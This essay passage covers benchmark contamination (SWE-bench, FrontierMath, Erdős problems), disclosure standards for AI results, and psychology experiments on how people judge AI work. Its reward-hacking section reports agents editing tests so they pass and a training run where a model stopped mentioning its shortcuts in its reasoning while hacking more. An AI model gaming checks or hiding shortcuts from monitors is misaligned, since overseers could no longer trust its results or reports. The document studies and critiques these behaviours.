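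Contamination usually happens without anyone deciding to cheat. Developers train models on text and code from much of the public internet, where people also post and discuss benchmark questions and answers. Careful benchmark authors put a "canary string" in their files, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to exclude those files from training. The search misses any question that somebody has pasted into a forum without the string.

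The simplest check is to give a model a question's reference number or a few of its words and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces the answer word for word, including details that nobody could work out, it has almost certainly seen that answer before. A model that can't recite the answer may still have seen it, and may do better on the test as a result.

Auditors can measure how much a leak matters by writing a second version of the benchmark, with new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and comparing scores on the two. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by writing about 1,200 new problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new set, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both.

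Auditors can also use questions that nobody had answered when the model's training data ended. Newer models' training data may include the answers, so auditors have to keep finding new questions.

A fourth approach is to keep the questions secret, as the research institute Epoch AI does with most of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. But according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20 so it can compare a model's results on the two groups. With so few problems, the comparison would catch only cheating that raised scores a lot. If a model solved about half of them, its two success rates would have to differ by about 29 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

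### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of how well models write software. It consists of 500 problems from the history of 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the code as it stood before a programmer fixed it. It has to write a fix without seeing the tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

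In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, changing its approach over 15 turns to draw out what they had memorized. All three could recite parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a reference number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for a bug in how a program checked usernames, including the line numbers.

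GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the project had added such a setting around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the best score on the benchmark had risen 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. So memory could account for a gain of that size, although earlier models may have remembered some of the same problems.

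Other researchers asked models which files a programmer had edited to fix a bug, without telling them anything else about the project. The models did this six times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on two other collections of Python bugs, though it should be impossible with so little information.

The benchmark also had the opposite fault of rejecting fixes that worked. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never gave. If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a score of 95% would reflect a model's memory rather than its skill.

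Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the problems contained errors, but the 82 faulty problems OpenAI found already make up 16%. Epoch also guards against a different kind of cheating, in which a model looks up the answer during the test. It cuts off the model's internet access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix.

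A fix that passes the tests without cheating may still not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench reviewed AI agents' fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected many of them. That is a good reason not to use the score to forecast how much work an agent can take over, but it doesn't show that the agents cheated.

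In February OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, because it had found fewer leaks there and no model that could recite a complete fix. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. In one, the description specified one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two. In others, the tests were so lax that an unfinished fix could pass.

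Broken tasks can't explain why the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of tasks are broken, the worst case is that the early model passed none of them and the later model passed all of them. The early model would then have solved 23.3 out of 70 sound tasks, or 33%, and the later model 50.3 out of 70, or 72%. Leaks could still explain part of the rise, since nobody has ruled out that a model can remember a fix it can't recite.

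### Ten problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists which are open. In an October 2025 post that is no longer up, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution.

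The critics were right about Weil's claim, but the mistake was his, not the model's. Mark Sellke, who had worked on the searches, had described the ten problems more carefully as "listed as open". A month later Bubeck, Lupsasca and colleagues (2025) accurately placed the results in a chapter headed "Deep literature search". Finding a forgotten paper that answers a question is useful, but it is weak evidence that a model can prove anything new.

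A false claim that a model did something is not evidence that it can't do it, either. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had simply scraped answers off the internet, and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was getting fuzzier. As with a leaked test, learning that Weil's claim was false should only have returned readers to what they believed before he posted it.

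The next claim also failed. On Christmas morning 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had got GPT-5.2 to solve problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. But by January 4 the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

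Such successes were still rare. That January, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a new database of attempts in which AI succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on easier problems. In February, Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported that AI had helped settle around 100 Erdős problems, at first by finding existing solutions and in at least two cases with an original proof.

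In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The result can't be dismissed as a literature search, because most mathematicians had believed the conjecture and the model refuted it with tools from a distant field. Gowers wrote that if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

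The same month, a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine results were separate statements belonging to seven problems, and that the agent had clearly resolved four of those. Two of the other three are still open. It is fairly typical for an audit to reduce a claim without refuting all of it.

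### Testing models on problems that nobody has solved

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom built their own test so that developers could not choose which results to show. Bloom picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting Erdős statements that were open in August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Every model got one attempt per problem, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, without human help or internet access.

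GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

These scores probably understate what the models can do, because a model may find a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

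Epoch then let GPT-6 Astra try again, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more. The repeated attempts show where luck mattered. The model solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so luck is a poor explanation for those. It solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. It failed 172 times in total on 56 others. The five solutions cost more than $220,000, and a press release that mentioned only the solutions would have left out both the failures and the cost.

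By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Outsiders could spend as much as they liked, so this 25% isn't comparable to the earlier 3%. But no answer was known in August, so the first solution to each problem can't have come from a leak.

Models have improved on other fresh tests too. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved in their research but never published. In the project's second round, the organisers ran four AI systems and sent the answers to expert referees. Adamczewski and Bloom report that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

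Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports about 75% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for Claude Fable 5 on a corrected version. Some of that rise came from the corrections. Digital Applied (2026) reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 deleted across the benchmark, and that scores rose for all models while the rankings hardly changed. OpenAI's access to 28 of the problems can't easily explain the result, because the leading model belongs to its competitor Anthropic.

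### Reward hacking

A model can also get a high score without remembering the answer or doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) describes a company that asks an agent to repair a program and checks the repair with automatic tests. The agent edits the tests so that they pass. In an older example from DeepMind, researchers wanted an agent to stack one block on another and rewarded it according to the height of the first block's underside. The agent raised the underside by turning the block over, without stacking it.

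Neither case requires an intention to deceive. Developers train models by rewarding whatever passes a check, so they reward cheating if it passes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* says that many training tasks seem to have been faulty or impossible, which leaves cheating as the only way to earn the reward. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks. It still refused to help ordinary users with terrorism, but Anthropic could get it to misbehave by telling it that it would be graded. If other models learn the same habit, they will cheat more on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so benchmark scores need closer inspection than everyday work does.

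Auditors can check whether a model cheated by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, where models often mention their shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this check can fail. In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied by accident to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

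*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more figures from Google's full safety report. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. If those signs track the number of hacks, the model committed about 4.1 times as many unmentioned hacks at the end as at the start. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the mistaken penalty, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and Google didn't use it for any released model, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often Gemini cheats. But they show that an auditor has to check the solution itself, because clean reasoning may only mean that the model has learned not to mention the shortcut.

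Checkers can also be much harder to fool. For the Erdős test, Adamczewski and Bloom assumed that models would try to cheat. A model could, for example, change a definition to make the conjecture trivial, or add the conclusion as an assumption. The checker therefore compares every definition with a trusted copy, rejects extra assumptions and runs on a machine the model can't reach.

The latest models seem to cheat less. In December 2026 TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reported on 25 scenarios in which the security company Gray Swan gave agents a chance to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other companies, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated at least 10% of the time. Even at the lowest rate, an agent given 100 chances to cheat has about a 55% probability of cheating at least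 once, if the chances are independent.

### What a developer has to disclose

Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that most public evidence about AI and mathematics does not come from controlled tests. Developers announce successes and leave out failures. They often omit the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power and how much of the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different models on the same problems, so we can't tell whether a celebrated result needed the newest model.

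A developer who wants a result to withstand the charge of cheating should therefore publish quite a lot:

| What to publish | The doubt it answers |
| --- | --- |
| Every problem tried, with the number of attempts and the failures | The model got lucky |
| The computing power and cost of all attempts | Only enormous spending made it possible |
| The prompts, and everything people contributed along the way | A person did the hard part |
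| When the training data ends, whether it includes customers' work, and who searched for earlier solutions | The model had already seen the answer |
| The complete output and the code that graded it | The model fooled the grader |
| Results from other models under the same conditions | An older model could have done it too |

The list of problems is most convincing if the developer finalizes it before starting, because a list written afterwards can leave out the failures.

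Companies are furthest from meeting this standard on training data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that rates AI developers on transparency, marks Google down for not saying which of its products supply the user data it trains on. Buckmaster wanted this kind of information from OpenAI.

Some training data is commercially sensitive, and no company will publish all of it. But a company can let outsiders test its models. Epoch tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and reported the model's 66 failures along with its two successes.

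## Experiments on how people change their standards when AI succeeds

Audits can establish whether a machine cheated, but not why people suspect cheating or why they may be unimpressed by a result they accept as genuine. To study those reactions, psychologists give a large group of people the same story, picture or news item, change one detail for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two halves' answers. Random assignment means the halves should start with similar opinions about AI, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the changed detail.

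Many of these experiments measure something close to dismissal, such as how much people enjoy a poem, rather than dismissal itself, so the exact questions participants were asked matter.

### What people call essentially human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford, noticed that people discussing AlphaGo's victories often sounded defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. They suspected that these people were changing their standards in response to AI's success, and in 2023 they published five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, to test the idea.

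*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes an experiment on how reading about AI affects people's views of what makes us human. The researchers listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them to some degree, such as using logic and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love, seemed distinctively human, and a survey of 200 people confirmed that the public saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on those. About 800 other people then read an article about either the "Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

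Further experiments tested other explanations, such as that participants had guessed what the researchers hoped to find and responded accordingly. The effect kept appearing, and just mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce it.

People who read about AI gave more weight to love and humour, but no less to logic and memory. Santoro and Monin had also expected people to decide that logic and memory matter less now that machines have them, so people changed their standards in at most one of the two ways expected.

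Participants in these experiments did not have to judge an AI achievement, and their ratings could shift without anyone belittling a machine. In the same way, because bats also fly, someone who has just read about them may call feathers more essential to being a bird than they would have after reading about trees, while still accepting that bats can fly.

The survey of 200 people contains a more direct sign that people underrate AI. On average, respondents thought humans were more capable than AI at all 20 attributes, including doing computations, even though a cheap phone does arithmetic millions of times faster than any person. They may have taken "doing computations" to include knowing which sums are worth doing.

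The same two researchers ran all five studies, collecting their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they ask whether people who now routinely use these models still feel threatened by each advance. Anyone repeating the experiment today would have to revise the list, because many users would say a chatbot has a personality.

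### Standards for human artists

*Moving the Goal Posts* tests whether AI art changes what people look for in art made by humans. It compares discussions in Reddit's art forums and critics' reviews on the website Artnet from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with those from after. After the release, both forum users and critics gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI, relative to criteria that do.

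The timing is weak evidence about the cause. ChatGPT began as a text generator, and the image generators that upset many artists, such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, had come out a few months earlier. Many other things could also have changed what people wrote on Reddit over the same period.

The researchers therefore ran a preregistered experiment too, meaning that they recorded their hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick whichever comparison supported their hypothesis. Some participants rated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others saw only human-made sculptures. Those who had started with the AI-made sculpture gave more importance to criteria that apply less to AI when rating the human-made one.

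This is a real change of standard, and it affects human artists. It could hurt sculptors known for flawless technique and help those with an interesting story to tell about their work. The Fields medallists asked for a similar change in mathematics when they put understanding ahead of theorems. The experiment doesn't show whether the new criteria are better, or whether participants thought any less of the AI sculpture.

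### The AI-label penalty

People often rate the same work lower when they believe an AI made it. Researchers can isolate this drop, called the AI-label penalty, by changing only the author's name on a text.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 online experiments on how labelling writing as AI-made changes people's ratings of it. In nearly all of them, participants read a poem or a piece of fiction that ChatGPT had written. The researchers told some readers that an AI wrote it and others that a person did, usually "a participant in a prior study" rather than a famous author. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. A story that would otherwise have scored 5 out of 7 would lose about 0.3 of a point.

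Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty against AI creative writing. They switched between poetry and prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. They told some readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry, and had others read about AI's impressive abilities beforehand. One experiment suggested that giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture increased the penalty, but two follow-ups with about 900 people each did not replicate this. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a total of 27,491 participants, who came from an online platform whose users tend to be fairly comfortable with technology.

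In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories by human writers. Readers who thought an AI had written the story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than readers who thought a person had. The drop was almost the same, 0.390 points, among readers who thought a person had written it with an AI model.

Results from individual experiments were more mixed than the average. In one with 2,755 readers, the AI label lowered enjoyment but made no clear difference to ratings of quality or creativity. The data end in June 2024, and readers have seen much more AI writing since then.

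Outside creative writing, the penalty has been shrinking. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI, involving 76,142 people. The average effect was a Cohen's d of −0.21, which means responses to AI were less favourable than responses to humans by about a fifth of the typical spread in individual answers. At that size, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favourable than one responding to a human about 44% of the time.

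*Descriptive Statistics*, the published output of the same analysis, separates judgements of performance and competence from feelings and behaviour:

| Year of publication | Judgements of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020–2023 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

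In the most recent experiments, people judged AI about as competent as humans but still liked it somewhat less. This weakens the argument that the label penalty proves the public underrates AI, since underrating is a matter of competence. The trend is uncertain because each row covers different experiments about different products. Results also varied so much that, by the analysis's estimate, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.2 to +0.8.

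Some experiments have found no overall penalty. In *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, Messingschlager and Appel (2023) told people that either an AI or a human had made a picture, and found no significant difference in how much they appreciated it in two experiments, with 176 and 381 people. These results are still compatible with a small penalty, because if the true effect was −0.21, an experiment with 381 people split evenly would detect it only about half the time, and one with 176 less than a third of the time.

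People can also say they like something less without acting any differently. Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a short story that he attributed either to a human or to an AI, and measured how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. People rated the story lower when it was attributed to an AI, but they spent as long reading it and would pay and work just as much to see the ending. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. In the one experiment where Raj and colleagues let readers give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample, the label likewise didn't change how many did so.

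Even a large penalty on fiction labeled as AI-written wouldn't necessarily be a mistake. Parents may prefer their own child's drawing to a better one by a stranger without misjudging either. Similarly, a reader who wants to hear from another person has a good reason to care who wrote a story. They are mistaken only if the label changes their view of how well the sentences work.

### Effort, authenticity and threat

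Part of the penalty may come from the effort heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how good something is by how much work seems to have gone into it. Justin Kruger and three colleagues proposed it in 2004. In one of their experiments, people rated the same poem higher if they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of four. A chatbot writes a poem in seconds, so people who use this shortcut will probably rate the poem lower.

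The evidence for the effort heuristic, the shortcut of judging work by the effort behind it, is weaker than its fame suggests. According to FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Ziano and colleagues (2023) successfully repeated an experiment with paintings, but their first attempt at the poem experiment failed and their second gave a mixed result. *Of great art and untalented artists* (2008) found that what people infer from an artist's effort depends on which theory of art they have in mind, and that it changed with whether they had heard that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. Someone who believes in talent can treat speed as a sign of genius, as admirers of Mozart do.

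In three of their experiments, Raj and colleagues asked a total of about 9,000 readers how much effort had gone into the text. Among readers who gave similar answers, the AI penalty disappeared or even reversed, as the effort heuristic predicts. But adjusting for how authentic readers found the text had much the same effect in every experiment that measured authenticity, so the researchers favour authenticity as the explanation.

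Neither adjustment shows what causes the penalty. Readers rated effort, authenticity and the text itself in one sitting, and someone who disliked the label may have marked everything down. "Authentic" may also mean little more than "human-made", in which case it restates the penalty instead of explaining it. A better test would vary effort separately, for instance by telling some readers that the AI had written and rejected 400 drafts.

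If effort matters to people, it is probably human effort. They tend to dismiss a machine's hard work as brute force, as they did with Deep Blue. If they valued effort from any source, they would be impressed by how much OpenAI's agents wrote on the way to their Navier–Stokes proof. People can therefore mark an AI down both for writing a poem in three seconds and for using 10,000 agents on a proof.

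Kearns and McCorduck suspected that people belittle AI to protect a special place for humans. If they are right, the penalty should be larger among people who feel threatened. *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* supports this prediction. Participants gave AI-made products lower creativity ratings only when the products were highly useful, and the drop was particularly strong among people who saw generative AI as a threat. This looks a lot like defensiveness, since the penalty appeared only when the AI had done well. But Raj and colleagues measured threat to identity in two of their experiments, and it didn't explain the penalty in either. Fiction may be a poor test of whether threat to identity matters, since most readers don't write it.

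### Taking quality as a sign of a human author

Pictures and poems rarely come with a reliable label, so people guess who made them. In 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked readers which ones people had made and which picture they liked best. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

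Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the 9,152 people who had judged whether a human or AI had made their own favourite picture. Of these, 76.6% believed a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of everyone else who judged the same pictures. After allowing for differences between pictures and between people, being someone's favourite raised the chance that the person judged a picture human-made by 22.1 percentage points. The pattern appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI-made favourites as for human-made ones.

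The group most hostile to AI art still chose an AI-made picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the most favourable group and 52% if people had picked at random. In every group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they wrongly believed a human had made.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, as the label experiments suggest, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoy it. The picture data can't separate these explanations, because nobody can assign favourites at random. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated each of ten poems before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess that a human wrote it, even though the AI poems got higher ratings on average.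 Because the rating came first, it is more plausible that readers inferred the author from the quality, but they could have already suspected who wrote the poem when they rated it.

If people treat quality as evidence of a human author, they can underrate AI without being hostile to it. Suppose someone sees 20 AI-made pictures and loves ten of them. At the rates in the blog's test, they would recognise about two of those ten as AI-made, and four or five of the others. They would conclude that they like about a third of AI art, when they actually like half. They would be reasoning sensibly from a skewed sample, without having changed their standards, and they would notice less AI art as it improved.

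### Prior opinions and the logic of a text

Bias is easier to identify in judgments of logic than in judgments of taste, which have no right answer. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 people to score the logical reasoning in two texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. The texts were unlabelled, but about nine in ten readers worked out which was the AI's.

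Forty-nine readers rated the AI text 3.56 on average and the human text 4.20. The other 80, who had received some instruction in logic beforehand, rated them 3.46 and 3.78. Their gap was half as wide, mainly because they rated the human text lower than the first group did.

Readers who preferred the AI text praised its clear reasoning and supporting evidence, while those who preferred the human text complained that the same AI text had too little of either. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's existing views of AI's reasoning significantly influenced the scores they gave.

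That may well be true, but this comparison can't show it. With only one pair of texts, the person may simply have argued better than the AI. Readers also gave their opinion of AI writing in the same session as their scores, so someone who found the AI text illogical would naturally report that AI is weak at logic. To show that the opinion came first, researchers would have to record it before anyone read the texts and then tell a random half of the readers that the human text was the AI's.

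The sceptical readers were also right to call the AI text's evidence thin, whatever they thought of AI beforehand, because the studies it cited didn't exist. Readers who praised the evidence had been too trusting.

### Does understanding a system remove its magic?

Rodney Brooks said that AI stops being magical once people figure out how it works. If so, people who know more about AI should be harder to impress. Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in a 2025 paper, "Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity", that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. These people were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did things that seem to require human qualities. The researchers think this explains why people who knew less were more willing to use AI.

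This supports Brooks's point about magic, but it doesn't show that knowledge makes people dismissive. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it, and differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain this. Someone can lose their sense of wonder at a language model, as the commenter in the Willison thread did, and still predict correctly what it can do.

People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in education and occupation, and either difference could affect how keen they are to use it. To test the effect of this knowledge directly, researchers could teach a random half of a group how language models work, then ask everyone to predict which of 50 new problems a model will solve. The taught half would predict too few successes if learning the mechanism makes people dismissive, but would predict both successes and failures more accurately than the untaught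 half if it makes them better judges.

### Responsibility, credit and luck

When a person and an AI work together, people can dismiss the AI's part by giving the person all the credit. Two sets of experiments from 2026 measured how people divide responsibility between the two, but only when something went wrong.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which 1,801 people judged a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, when it was unclear who was at fault. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person. The effects ranged from d = 0.24 to 0.71, and the largest was more than three times the average label penalty. Participants did this even when they had to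 imagine being the human team member, which gave them a reason to blame the AI. The researchers attribute the effect to a belief that AI has less autonomy than a person. They didn't preregister the studies, and all the cases were imaginary.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that how much people see an AI as the cause of an outcome depends on who chose the method. In their story, an AI system gets money for a user by hacking bank accounts. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. In a second experiment, where the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. But when the researchers swapped the roles, people saw a human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing.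 Participants also attributed a large share of the causality to the AI's developer, which reduced the share they gave the user.

If people divided credit in the same way, OpenAI's agents would get most of it for Navier–Stokes, where staff set the goal and the agents found a method. Alpöge would get a larger share for the Riemann hypothesis because he chose the approach. But people may not assign praise by the same rules as blame. For example, they blame a bus driver for a crash but don't usually congratulate one for arriving safely.

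Neither set of experiments tested whether people put an AI's success down to luck. To find out, researchers could adapt a 1974 experiment by Kay Deaux and Tim Emswiller, who told participants that a man or a woman had done well at a task and asked how far skill or luck explained it. If the task seemed masculine, participants credited a man's success more to skill than a woman's identical success. Researchers could replace the woman with an AI. They should also vary what participants hear about its record, because it is reasonable to put a single success down to luck, but doing so after 45 successes in 50 attempts would be a sign of prejudice.

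### When people start to look like machines

Santoro and Monin's participants emphasised what separates humans from AI. In the experiments in Kim and McGill's *AI-induced dehumanization*, people instead came to see humans and machines as more alike. Those who encountered machines with social and emotional abilities credited them with something like a human mind. They then saw people, particularly employees, as less human and were more willing to mistreat them. Kim and McGill call this assimilation-induced dehumanisation, because people's view of other humans moves toward their lower view of the machine.

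Whether this happens depends on what the machine can do. PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes an experiment in which watching a robot dance made participants see people as less human if the robot's other abilities were comparable to a person's, but more human if they were superhuman. Another experiment, with 651 participants, compared descriptions of invented AI services, including a therapy program called EmpathicMind. A service with only intellectual abilities had a weaker dehumanising effect, apparently because participants didn't think it had much of a mind.

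*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued art less when it was labeled as AI-made, even when they said they couldn't tell it from human work. Comparing human art with art labeled as AI-made also raised their opinion of human creativity.

These findings are compatible because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human in general, while Kim and McGill looked at how people see and treat particular humans. Someone can believe that love is essential to being human and still be rude to a call-centre worker. The studies also portrayed AI differently. An article about an AI revolution presents it as a rival, whereas a friendly robot is more like a colleague.

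A single model today can both console a user and prove a new theorem, so it is hard to predict from these experiments which reaction will be stronger. A person who has come to see other people as a bit like machines has less need to belittle AI, and may respond to the claim that a language model only matches patterns by saying that people do too.

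## Experiments on how people judge AI from its successes and failures

People can misjudge AI without feeling threatened by it. If a new accountant can't work out 15% of 200, we don't ask them to prepare the company's tax return. Arithmetic and accounting skill go together in people, so we can infer a lot from one easy mistake. They don't necessarily go together in a machine, and someone who assumes they do may reject a system that could have done the tax return well.

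In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) turned this idea into a formal theory and tested it in several experiments. They describe the mistake as the projection of human difficulty, or assuming that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI.

### Judging ability from one result

The theory starts with how we judge other people. We assume that each person has some level of ability and each task some level of difficulty, and that a person usually succeeds when their ability exceeds the difficulty. Designers of school tests use the same assumptions to estimate a pupil's ability.

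Suppose half the pupils in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 10%. A weak pupil is then ten times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy problem (20% against 2%), but only about twice as likely to fail a hard one (90% against 40%). A teacher who sees one result from an unknown pupil should conclude the following:

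| Result the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance of solving another hard problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 35% |
| Failure on an easy problem | 9% | 15% |
| Failure on a hard problem | 31% | 25% |
| Success on an easy problem | 55% | 38% |
| Success on a hard problem | 86% | 53% |

The theory then adds an assumption about how people judge machines:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

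λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much someone projects human difficulty onto an AI. If a problem has a difficulty of 90 for people and 20 for an AI, someone with a λ of 0.5 will judge its difficulty for the AI to be 55.

A teacher who reasoned about a machine as about the pupil would be misled if the machine solved 82% of problems, however hard people find them. After seeing it fail an easy problem, the teacher would give it a 15% chance of solving the next hard one, when the true chance is 82%. Seeing it solve a hard problem would lead the teacher to expect it to solve about 95% of easy ones, when it will solve only 82%.

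The teacher doesn't know the machine's true success rate, so any failure should lower their opinion of the machine somewhat. But if a problem's difficulty for humans is unrelated to the machine's results, failing an easy problem should lower that opinion no more than failing a hard one.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international test of school mathematics and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they put the same questions to ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, more than the average person, but it got about one in five wrong at every level of difficulty, even among the questions that almost everyone got right.

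How hard a question was for humans was therefore useless for predicting ChatGPT's mistakes, but people used it anyway. The researchers rewarded 911 people for accurately predicting ChatGPT's results, and another 222 for predicting those of a randomly chosen person. When the share of adults who got a question wrong was 10 percentage points higher, forecasts were about 3 points lower for ChatGPT and nearly 7 points lower for a person. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve around 90% of the easiest questions and 65% of the hardest.

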